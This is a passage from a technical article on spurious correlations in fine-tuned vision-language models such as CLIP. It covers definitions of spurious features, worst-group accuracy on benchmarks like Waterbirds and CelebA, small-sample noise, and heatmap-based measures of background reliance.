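# Spurious correlations and group robustness in fine-tuned vision-language models

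## Vision-language models, fine-tuning and spurious features

An image classifier can learn to recognise a class by something that merely accompanies it. For example, a model fine-tuned to sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds might label a duck standing in a wood as a landbird. Nearly every waterbird in its training data had water behind it and nearly every landbird had land, so the background alone predicts the correct label for 95% of the training images. The background is a spurious feature, and its link with the label in the training data is a spurious correlation.

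Average accuracy hides errors of this kind. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) trained a large model on this task and measured an average accuracy of 96.8%, weighting each combination of bird and background by its share of the training data. Accuracy on waterbirds over land was 58.1%. A model's worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any such combination, or group, and a model is group-robust if that figure is high and close to the average.

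### Two encoders and one embedding space

The model in that experiment was CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a vision-language model (VLM), which is a model trained on images and text together. CLIP only measures how well an image and a text match, whereas some VLMs answer questions in free text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

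CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder is either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a Transformer, with 63 million parameters at its base size. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and a learned matrix, called the projection layer, maps that vector into a space that images and texts share. Dividing the mapped vector by its length gives the embedding of the image or text. Because all embeddings have length 1, the inner product of any two is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

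Training works on batches of N pairs, and Radford and colleagues used a very large N of 32,768. Among the N × N possible pairings in a batch only N are real, and the training task is to pick those out. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of the i-th image, $v_i$ for the embedding of its own text and $\tau$ for the temperature, a positive number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The contrastive loss is then

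$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_k/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{u_k\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

For a given image, the left-hand fraction compares its similarity to its own text with its similarity to all N texts in the batch. The right-hand fraction does the same for a given text and all N images. Both fractions approach 1, and the loss approaches 0, as real pairs become much more similar than false ones. The temperature is a learned parameter, which Radford and colleagues started at 0.07, and they capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable.

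The formula has no term for objects or backgrounds. If a caption reads "ducks on the pond", the ducks and the pond both help distinguish it from the other captions in the batch, so the loss falls whichever one the encoders learn to detect.

The same machinery classifies images without any training on the task, which is zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a waterbird.", and the text encoder turns it into a class embedding $w_c$. An image with embedding $u$ then gets the class probabilities

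$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{u\cdot w_c/\tau}}{\sum_{c'}e^{u\cdot w_{c'}/\tau}}$$

and the highest wins. With $\tau$ at 0.01, the smallest value the cap allows, a similarity of 0.30 to one class and 0.25 to the other already yields a probability above 99%. Mathematically this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder instead of from labelled images. The wording matters somewhat: on ImageNet, a benchmark of a thousand object classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points by using a sentence instead of the bare class name and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 different sentences. Their best model reached 76.2% there without seeing any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

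Zero-shot classifiers can still rely on spurious features. Radford and colleagues argue that a zero-shot classifier cannot exploit patterns peculiar to a dataset on which it never trained, but they add in a footnote that it can exploit correlations common to its pre-training data and the test data. For example, *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) shows a picture of a water ouzel, a bird that lives along fast streams, that zero-shot CLIP identifies correctly because of the water around it.

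### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on data for one task. The usual objective is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the N training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)$$

Here $x_n$ is an image, $y_n$ its label, $f_\theta$ the classifier and $\ell$ the loss on one example. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Each image has weight 1/N, whatever it shows. Waterbirds, the benchmark the duck example is based on, has 4,795 training images, of which 56 show a waterbird against a land background. A model can misclassify all 56 and still be right on 98.8% of the training set.

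The practitioner chooses which parameters $\theta$ contains, and the options differ in size by orders of magnitude. The last column of the table gives example sizes for two classes, 512-dimensional embeddings and a text encoder of the same width.

| What the training changes | How many numbers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Both encoders and both projection layers | 63 million in the text encoder alone |
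| Projection layers | Encoder width × embedding size, for each encoder | 262,144 on the text side |
| Linear probe | Embedding size × number of classes | 1,024 |
| Adapter | 2 × embedding size × hidden size | 131,072 with a hidden size of 128 |
| Prompt vectors | Number of vectors × their width | 8,192 for 16 vectors |
| Low-rank updates | Rank × (rows + columns), for each matrix updated | 2,048 for one 512 × 512 matrix at rank 2 |

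Yang and colleagues trained the projection layers and froze both encoders, partly to save computation and partly because this had improved average and worst-group accuracy in their preliminary runs. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) trains only the image-side projection, updating 0.45% as many parameters as a comparable method for the full encoder.

A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on the frozen image embeddings, without the text encoder. An adapter keeps the text side and inserts a small network between the image embedding and the comparison with the class embeddings. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) describes a two-layer version that computes $W_2^\top\sigma(W_1^\top u)$, where $W_1$ projects the embedding $u$ into fewer dimensions, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and $W_2$ expands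 the result again. The adapters in its experiments had 0.1% to 0.3% as many parameters as the original model. TIP-Adapter can be larger because it turns the embeddings of the training images into weights, so its size grows with the number of examples, as *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) points out. That paper instead proposes adding a single multiplier per class to a linear probe.

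Prompt tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains part of its input. It replaces the text encoder's embeddings of written words such as "a photo of a" with learned vectors. There are few of these vectors, but each training step has to run through the encoder, so the method takes more compute than its parameter count suggests. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the encoders' weights. It adds a correction $BA$ to a weight matrix $W$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide, and trains only $B$ and $A$.

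Researchers still disagree about how much accuracy is lost when fine-tuning doesn't update all of a model's weights. With sixteen training images per class and a large ViT, *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports an average of 86.9% over eleven datasets for low-rank updates and 81.7% for a small adapter. In the same year, the work on the visual projector still described full fine-tuning as resource-intensive and often worse than a linear probe. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) attributes the poor results to the optimiser, reporting that when examples are few, Adam, the usual choice, fails where plain stochastic gradient descent succeeds. All of these comparisons use average accuracy.

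The number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to group robustness. A linear probe is one of the lightest interventions, but when Zhang and Ré fitted one to the Waterbirds embeddings of a CLIP ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy fell to 7.9% from a zero-shot baseline of 36.6%, even though average accuracy rose from 92.2% to 93.5%. Radford and colleagues had seen a milder effect when they fitted a probe on ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet but fell slightly on average across seven other natural image datasets. They asked whether the gain came from spurious correlations and said they had no confident answer.

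### What makes a feature spurious

Suppose each image in a task has a correct label $y$, and let $a$ be an attribute of the image, such as its background. The attribute is spurious for that task if it carries information about the label in the training data, so that $P(y\mid a)$ differs from $P(y)$, but changing it while keeping the rest of the image fixed would not change the correct label. A core feature is part of what defines the class, so changing it can change the correct label. For example, an image of a duck is still correctly labeled "waterbird" if the background is changed to a meadow, but not if the duck is replaced with a sparrow.

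Definitions in the literature are often looser than this. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), calls a spurious attribute "non-predictive" of the label. That cannot be literally true of the training set, where the attribute predicts the label well enough to mislead a model, so the definition works only as a statement about what the label depends on. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, say that core features are always part of the object definition, whereas spurious features are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it. This is close to the second condition above, although the word "always" matters.

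Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Most photographs of boats contain water, so a classifier may rely on the water and miss a boat on a trailer. The water is spurious in this case because a boat on a trailer is still a boat. But if the label is "vessel under way", for a camera that counts traffic in a harbour mouth, the water is part of what the label means.

Yellow on taxis is harder to classify. Yang and colleagues, who discuss both examples, treat yellow as a healthy attribute that belongs to the class definition, and elsewhere as a necessary one that models overemphasise, but they also grant that not all taxis are yellow. These statements are hard to reconcile, because yellow is not necessary if some taxis are white. By the replacement test, the colour is spurious because a repainted taxi is still a taxi, even though the paint is physically on the car. If the task were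 to spot licensed cabs in a city that licenses only yellow ones, a repainted cab would no longer count and the colour would be core.

Under Singla and Feizi's written definition, yellow is a spurious feature for taxis because it is not always part of a taxi. But their crowd workers judged only whether highlighted image regions belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, with the majority of five deciding. Yellow paint is on the main object, so it would be labelled core. Workers in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) judged 630 of 5,000 class-feature pairs across ImageNet to be spurious, and that count would not include any feature like the taxi's colour.

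Heatmaps have no specific region to highlight when the spurious feature is a person's sex and the task is to recognise hair colour. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, 95% of the people with blond hair are women. Sex therefore predicts the label "blond", but it is spurious because a man with the same hair is just as blond. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that a method based on heatmaps may miss such non-spatial signals.

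CelebA also shows that a model may not rely on a correlation in the data. Yang and colleagues dropped the dataset from their study because the CLIP model did no worse on blond men. Zhang and Ré's results partly agree. Their zero-shot CLIP ResNet-50 had a modest gap between average accuracy (81.9%) and worst-group accuracy (74.0%), but after they trained a linear probe on the same embeddings, the figures were 94.7% and 11.9%. Some writers include reliance in the definition of "spurious". *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of controlled correlations, calls a correlated feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class, and harmful if it can trigger the prediction when no object of that class is in the image. It seems clearer to use "spurious" for the relation between feature and task, and to state separately whether a given model relies on the feature.

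### Three tests that can disagree

People call a feature spurious for three different reasons. It may merely predict the label in training, it may not be causal, or it may stop predicting the label after deployment. The same features often meet all three criteria, which is probably why people seldom separate them.

Core features and spurious features can both predict the label in training, so predicting the label is not enough to make a feature spurious. A waterbird's webbed feet, for example, predict its label at least as well as the pond does. The training data alone give no reason to rely on the feet rather than the pond.

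Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it arises by chance or because some third thing causes both variables. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives a counterexample to the practical use of this causal test. The phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so their correlation is technically spurious. But it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well.

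The causal test also has a problem with real photographs. *Spawrious* defines a non-causal feature as one that often occurs with a class but neither causes it nor results from it. The backgrounds in Waterbirds fit this definition because the dataset's makers cut birds out of one set of pictures and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. But a real duck is on a pond because it is a duck, so the class causes the background and the pond does not meet the definition. Most people would still want a bird classifier to recognise a duck in a wood. They presumably have in mind the replacement test, which concerns the correct label and not how the scene came about.

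The most popular test for whether a correlation is spurious is the deployment test. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a correlation is spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The standard example is a network that has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. *Change is Hard* (2023) defines a spurious correlation as one present in training data but not in test data. Whether a correlation is spurious then depends on the choice of test data. If a boat classifier is used only in a harbour, every boat will have water behind it, and the classifier's reliance on water will never show. If the same classifier is moved to a boatyard, it fails, although neither the feature nor the model has changed. Bell and Wang add that no correlation holds under every conceivable shift, so requiring a model to generalise is meaningful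 only if someone specifies what it should generalise to.

A fall in accuracy also doesn't prove that a spurious feature caused it. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined CounterAnimals, a benchmark that sorts animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set, with the hard set meant to expose CLIP's dependence on familiar backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. Using heatmaps of the regions that drove each prediction, they found that the share of background-driven errors was nearly the same in both sets, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Far more of the errors were confusions between similar species, such as a jaguar labelled a cheetah while the model attended to the animal. The split between foreground and background errors depends on the accuracy of the heatmaps, but the water ouzel example shows the converse problem, a correct prediction made for the wrong reason.

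In practice, researchers mix these tests with others. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The most common objection to a correlation was that it does not generalise (44% of papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), social harm (28%) and difference from human judgement (18%). Many papers gave more than one objection. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and mostly reflects what the developer wants. This is slightly overstated, because once the task is fixed, whether a boat on a trailer counts as a boat is a factual matter. The data do not fix the task, however. For example, ImageNet has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish, and one of its pictures shows an angler holding up a catch. The angler is irrelevant only because the dataset allows one label per image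 and that label is the fish.

The procedure of Yang and colleagues compares a model's accuracy on images with and without a given attribute. Accuracy can drop by the same amount for boats without water and taxis without yellow, and no statistic of the model's errors shows whether either attribute is spurious. Yang and colleagues therefore leave that decision to a practitioner who knows the domain, which takes far less work than labelling every image.

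### Imbalance, attack and unfairness

*Change is Hard* distinguishes spurious correlation from three problems that are easily confused with it: class imbalance, where one label is rarer than another; attribute imbalance, where one background, for example, is rare; and attributes that are absent from training. Waterbirds also has class imbalance, with 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. That imbalance alone would push a model towards answering "landbird" whatever the background. The spurious correlation comes from the split within the classes, where 1,057 of the waterbirds are over water and 56 are over land. Duplicating waterbird images until the classes were equal in size would still leave about 95% of the waterbirds over water.

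An adversarial perturbation is a change, often too slight for a human to notice, that someone makes to an image to alter the model's answer. The picture of the duck in the wood has not been altered, and the model fails on it because such pictures were rare in training. Radford and colleagues treat the two cases separately when they measure robustness, partly because earlier work had found that techniques that help against artificial changes often do not consistently improve performance on new natural images. The causes may still overlap, since Ye and colleagues trace both weaknesses in part to the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns over complex ones.

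Demographic unfairness, by contrast, does overlap with spurious correlation. A classifier that relies on ponds wrongs nobody, but when the spurious attribute is sex, or another characteristic protected by law or ordinary ethics, low accuracy on the minority group is both a spurious-correlation failure and a disparity between people. Work on one problem then bears directly on the other. Yet either can occur alone. A model may perform poorly on a group because it saw few examples of it, even if group and label are uncorrelated. Bell and Wang also describe toxic-language detectors that correctly learn that mentions of certain minorities often come with abuse, a stable pattern, but then flag harmless sentences containing the word "gay". That correlation is not spurious by the deployment test, because it holds on new data, but it is spurious by the replacement test, because replacing the word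 in a harmless sentence leaves the sentence harmless.

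## Groups and worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy depends on how researchers divide the images into groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) defined a group as one class paired with one value of the spurious attribute. Their Waterbirds benchmark has two classes and two backgrounds, which make four groups. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, because they break the correlation and are rare in the training data.

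### From groups to a single number

Let $D_g$ be the test images in group $g$ and $f(x)$ the classifier's answer for image $x$. The accuracy on a group, and the worst-group accuracy (WGA), are

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)=\frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y],\qquad \mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy moves in jumps, so training algorithms that target the worst group use the worst-group loss instead:

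$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(f)=\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of images in group $g$. The group with the highest loss does not always have the lowest accuracy, because a confident mistake adds more to the loss than a narrow one, while both lower accuracy equally.

Sagawa and colleagues used the worst group rather than, say, the mean over groups because a model's accuracy under any mixture of the groups is at least as high as its WGA. If a model meets the same four kinds of image after deployment, but in unknown proportions $q_g$, its accuracy will be $\sum_g q_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g$, and a weighted average is never smaller than its smallest term. WGA gives no guarantee for waterbirds in snow if no group contains them.

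Zhang and Ré define group robustness by a small gap between average accuracy and worst-group accuracy (WGA). Reporting the gap alone is risky. One size of CLOOB, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, has a zero-shot gap of 27.0 points on Waterbirds, about half the 55.6 points they measured for CLIP ResNet-50. But CLOOB's average accuracy is only 51.1%, which is close to guessing, and its WGA of 24.1% is lower than CLIP's 36.6%.

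A dataset can have more than one spurious attribute. With $M$ attributes, where attribute $m$ takes $|A_m|$ values, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ classes, the number of groups is

$$K=|\mathcal{Y}|\cdot\prod_{m=1}^{M}|A_m|$$

Two classes and two binary attributes give eight groups. Ten binary attributes would give 2,048 groups, and the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds would average just over two per group. In practice, worst-group accuracy only works for a short list of attributes chosen in advance.

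### Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars

Waterbirds images combine birds from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, with backgrounds from Places, a collection of landscape and room photographs. Minority groups make up a much larger share of the 5,794 test images than of the training images, which makes the accuracy estimates for those groups more precise.

CelebA's training set has 162,770 real portraits, with hair colour as the label and sex as the spurious attribute. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 images, compared with 22,880 for blond women.

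UrbanCars also consists of composite images, but it has two spurious attributes. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Each car appears on an urban or country background, next to an urban or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Car type, background and object type together define eight groups. In the hardest case, both the background and the object suggest the wrong class, as with a pickup on a city street beside a traffic light.

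*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports zero-shot tests of 194 public models on CelebA and UrbanCars. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and WGA was 0.68 on CelebA but only 0.27 on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had WGAs of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars, so average accuracy on a general benchmark is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy on each group. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to UrbanCars' second spurious attribute. That may be right, but the benchmarks also differ in subject and in whether the images are real, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the number of attributes.

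Low WGA can have causes other than a spurious attribute. Zhang and Ré distinguish spurious confounders, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, from two other kinds of group shift. In a subclass shift, the groups are finer categories within a class. For example, the class "ape" in Living-17, a set of animal classes drawn from ImageNet, includes gibbons and gorillas. In a data-source shift, the groups are images of the same class from different collections. CLIP ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 86.7% on Living-17 but a WGA of 6.0%, a wider gap than on Waterbirds, presumably because the model fails to recognise one kind of animal rather than because a background misleads it. The remedies also differ, since a linear probe raised WGA to 53.3% on Living-17, where the groups are almost equal in size, but lowered it on Waterbirds.

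### A worked example

Yang and colleagues give the accuracy of the pre-trained CLIP ResNet-50 on each Waterbirds group.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 93.44% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 44.92% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 59.03% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 91.59% |

The worst-group accuracy (WGA) is 44.9%, for landbirds on water. This is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the background biases the model towards the wrong answer.

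What the average comes to depends on the weights. The plain mean over the four groups is 72.2%. Most papers report the adjusted average, which weights each group's test accuracy by its number of training images $n_g$ to undo the balancing of the test set:

$$\frac{\sum_g n_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g}{\sum_g n_g}=\frac{3498(93.44)+184(44.92)+56(59.03)+1057(91.59)}{4795}\approx 90.8\%$$

The gap is 45.9 points with the adjusted average and 27.3 points with the plain mean. The two minority groups together carry 5% of the weight in the adjusted average. If the model got all their images wrong, the adjusted average would still be 88.4%.

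WGA also combines errors from reliance on the background with errors from a bias toward one class, as the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 shows. It correctly classifies 99.29% of landbirds on land, 90.20% of landbirds on water, 33.96% of waterbirds on land and 55.61% of waterbirds on water. Switching to the misleading background lowers its accuracy by 9 points on landbirds and 22 on waterbirds, compared with 49 and 33 points for the ResNet, even though the ViT's WGA of 34.0% is lower. The ViT's bigger problem is that it predicts "landbird" too often on any background, and even on water it classifies only slightly more than half of waterbirds correctly. Moving the threshold between the two classes might correct much of that bias without changing which features the model uses.

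Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by reporting the drop in accuracy within each class, which they call the domain gap. They trained their own CLIP and a modified version, CLIPpy, which builds the image embedding from the strongest response at any location in the image. With three answers to choose from, the ordinary model's accuracy on waterbirds fell from 80.2% to 48.1% when the background changed from water to land, while CLIPpy's fell from 76.9% to 74.9%. The domain gap has the opposite weakness to WGA, since a model that always answers "landbird" has a domain gap of zero. Reporting all four group accuracies avoids both problems.

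### Noise in small groups

The worst group is often the smallest, so the headline figure often rests on the fewest images. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men. The worst-group test accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues report for CelebA all fit this count; their best figure, 88.3%, is 159 out of 180. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.883\times 0.117}{180}}\approx 0.024$$

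or 2.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 93%. Another of their models scored 86.7%, which means that it misclassified only three more men. Zhang and Ré report beating the previous best method on CelebA by 0.2 points, 90.0% to 89.8%. If blond men were the worst group for both methods, as they usually are on this benchmark, the difference is less than half a portrait. Their figures are means over three training runs, but repeated runs only average out the randomness of training. All of them use the same 180 faces. Two models tested on the same images do share some of the luck of the draw, so a paired comparison can detect smaller differences than two separate intervals suggest.

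Taking the minimum over groups also biases WGA downward. If a model's true accuracy is exactly 90% on each of four groups of 180 test images, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 87.7%, because chance pushes some measurements below 90%. With eight groups, it will average about 86.8%. A benchmark with more groups therefore yields a somewhat lower WGA even for a model that is equally accurate on all groups.

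There are even fewer test images for a single ImageNet class. Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on pictures of baby pacifiers with and without a baby. Their test set has 50 images per class, so one image changes accuracy by at least two percentage points. In three rows of their results, the "worst" accuracy is higher than the average, for example 96.2% against 94.9% for ordinary training. A minimum over groups cannot exceed their average, so that column must report something else. They acknowledge that the test set is small and rely more on the heatmaps.

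### Validation labels as hidden supervision

Computing WGA on a validation set requires an attribute label for every validation image. Many methods described as needing no group labels use these labels to decide when to stop training. Yang and colleagues evaluate every fine-tuned model at the checkpoint with the highest validation WGA, including the variant of their method meant for data without attribute labels. Zhang and Ré state that they assume group labels for validation but not for training. They use validation WGA to choose the stopping point, learning rate, weight decay and prompt wording, as well as the procedure that supplies their method's initial predictions.

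These choices can matter more than the training method. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, WGA was 60.0% if they trained it to convergence and 6.7% if they stopped after a few epochs. Average accuracy differed much less, at 97.3% and 93.8%, respectively. Without group labels, picking the model with the highest average accuracy might have worked here, but it fails on CelebA. The model with the highest average there (95.8%) was trained with a strong penalty on large weights, and its WGA was 37.8%, compared with 41.1% for the model trained to convergence.

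Both Yang and colleagues and Zhang and Ré also use validation WGA to select their trained baselines, so their comparisons between methods are reasonably fair. However, a practitioner with no group labels can't select models this way and should expect a lower WGA than the papers report. Labelling a validation set takes less work than labelling a training set, but it still requires knowing which attribute to label.

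### The same model at 36.6% and 44.9%

Zhang and Ré report a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 36.6% for CLIP ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, while Yang and colleagues report 44.9% for the same model and benchmark. Neither evaluation involved further training, so randomness in training can't explain the difference.

The most visible difference is in the prompts. Yang and colleagues use the 80 sentence templates published with CLIP by Radford and colleagues. Zhang and Ré use one, "This is a picture of a [class name].", which they selected for its WGA on the validation set, yet their result is lower. Neither team tested whether the prompts account for the 8.3 points, and the two pipelines may also differ in other ways.

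Prompts can have an effect of this size. When Zhang and Ré named the background in the text, as in "a waterbird on a land background", the WGA of the same ResNet rose from 36.6% to 55.9%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 87.8%. On CelebA, such prompts lowered its WGA from 74.0% to 70.8%. Changing the wording moves the class embeddings, which moves the boundary between the classes, and many minority images probably lie near that boundary.

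On UrbanCars, the class names "urban" and "country" are ambiguous in prompts because they describe the background as well as the car. Sarridis and colleagues therefore wrote prompts with body types, such as "sedan" and "sports" for urban cars and "jeep" and "pickup" for country cars. Improvements over zero-shot accuracy depend on prompt choices like these. A fine-tuned model with a worst-group accuracy of 77.5% has gained 32.6 points over a baseline of 44.9%, but 40.9 points over a baseline of 36.6%.

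### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can answer correctly on a minority group and still not be looking at the bird. Yang and colleagues tried to measure this with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to estimate which regions of an image raise the score of a given class. Let $M_y$ be the heatmap for class $y$ and $B$ a map that is 1 inside the box around the bird and 0 elsewhere. Their overlap score, with sums over all pixels $i$, is

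$$\mathrm{IoU}(M,B)=\frac{\sum_{i}\min\big(M(i),\,B(i)\big)}{\sum_{i}\max\big(M(i),\,B(i)\big)}$$

This generalises intersection-over-union, the usual measure of overlap between two regions, to heatmaps with intermediate values. The adjusted version (AIoU) compares the heatmap of the correct class $y$ with that of whichever other class overlaps the box most:

$$\mathrm{AIoU}=\frac{\mathrm{IoU}(M_y,B)}{\mathrm{IoU}(M_y,B)+\max_{y'\neq y}\mathrm{IoU}(M_{y'},B)}$$

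A value of 0.5 means both heatmaps cover the bird equally well. The next table gives the results for three versions of CLIP ResNet-50. "Plain" fine-tuning uses CLIP's original contrastive loss. The corrected model is also trained with losses that Yang and colleagues designed to separate the classes from their backgrounds.

| Model | WGA | AIoU, landbird on land | AIoU, landbird on water | AIoU, waterbird on land | AIoU, waterbird on water |
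|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 44.9% | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.541 | 0.537 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 77.1% | 0.098 | 0.128 | 0.929 | 0.885 |
| Corrected | 77.5% | 0.601 | 0.587 | 0.714 | 0.715 |

The two fine-tuned models are indistinguishable by WGA. But on landbirds over water, the group with the lowest accuracy, the plain model has an AIoU of 0.128 and the corrected model has 0.587. Yang and colleagues call these values the worst-group AIoU, although the plain model's AIoU is even lower for landbirds on land, at 0.098. They conclude that only the corrected model is right for the right reasons.

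The plain model could produce these numbers without using the background. Its heatmap for "waterbird" covers the bird far better than its heatmap for "landbird" does, whichever bird is in the picture. This could happen if the model detected waterbird features and predicted "landbird" whenever it found none. AIoU is also a ratio, so it can be high even when both heatmaps mostly miss the bird.

The contrast nearly disappears on the ViT. Plain fine-tuning has a WGA of 89.7% and a worst-group AIoU of 0.697, compared with 90.5% and 0.709 for the corrected model. Ordinary cross-entropy training even gives a higher AIoU than training on the worst-group loss (0.680 against 0.644), although its WGA is 33 points lower. Either the heatmaps are only loosely related to the ViT's reliance on the background, or Grad-CAM does not capture the relation.

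Independent evidence casts doubt on Grad-CAM. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether heatmaps identify the pixels that matter by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with noise, about 0.5% of the image at a time, and tracking accuracy over 100 steps. If a heatmap is faithful, accuracy falls quickly and the area under the accuracy curve is small. For a CLIP ViT on ImageNet, the area was 0.342 with Grad-CAM and 0.383 with the model's raw attention weights, a very crude method that Grad-CAM beat only slightly. This test used a ViT, so it does not directly discredit the ResNet heatmaps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM may not match what the model attends to, but defend it as useful in practice for debugging.

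### Newer measures of background reliance

Agarwal and colleagues proposed a replacement in 2025, Concept Cluster Importance (CCI). It groups the patches of an image into clusters with similar embeddings, for example seven, so that one cluster might cover the bird and another the water. It then blocks the model's attention to one cluster at a time, in every layer, and records how far the similarity between image and text falls. If the similarity is $s$ for the whole image and $s_k$ without cluster $k$, the importance of that cluster is

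$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

In the pixel-removal test, CCI had an area of 0.181, about half that of Grad-CAM. But if the bird and the water are each enough for the correct answer, blocking either one changes little, so CCI makes both look unimportant. The weights also become hard to interpret if blocking some clusters raises the similarity, because the terms in the denominator can then cancel.

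To find the cause of an error, Agarwal and colleagues compared the CCI heatmap with an automatic outline of the object and used the overlap to classify the error as background-driven or foreground-driven. They applied this method to COVAR, a benchmark they built from 33 ImageNet classes with 50 photographs each. An image-editing model placed the object from each photograph in front of 20 backgrounds, from a living room to a desert, which gave 33,000 images. Eleven changes to each image, including new viewpoints, smaller objects, flips and crops, brought the total to 396,000.

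Replacing only the backgrounds lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. Part of the drop may come from flaws in the edited images, since the originals were unedited.

COVAR's main contribution is to show that similar drops in accuracy can have different causes. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 56.5% on the images with new backgrounds, and 17.1% of its errors were background-driven. With a new viewpoint, accuracy fell to 26.7% but the background-driven share of errors barely changed, at 16.7%. With a smaller object, accuracy fell to 28.3% and the share rose to 30.1%. Agarwal and colleagues infer that changes of viewpoint expose a general lack of robustness rather than reliance on the background. That inference needs some care, because background-driven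 errors also became more frequent with the new viewpoints, rising from about 7% of all images to 12%. With the smaller objects, they rose to 22%.

COVAR still has the problem of small groups. Pairing each class with each background gives 660 groups of 50 images each, so the standard error of a group's accuracy can reach 7 percentage points. The error shares also exclude correct answers that depend on the background. Agarwal and colleagues tested only zero-shot models, so their results do not show how fine-tuning changes these figures.

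## Why fine-tuned models rely on spurious features

A fine-tuned model can rely on an image's background because it learned to associate that background with a class during pre-training or fine-tuning. A zero-shot test before fine-tuning measures the reliance that came from pre-training. Testing the model again after fine-tuning and comparing the results shows how much fine-tuning changed that reliance.

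### What pre-training leaves behind

CLIP's contrastive loss rewards the use of anything in an image that helps match it to its caption. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with camera settings, a cue that people barely notice. Photographs captioned as football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The team sorted the captions of images from LAION, a public web collection, into 6,238 topics, then drew three training sets of 6.4 million images in which the association between topic and camera settings was weak, natural or strong (0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 on a scale from 0 to 1).

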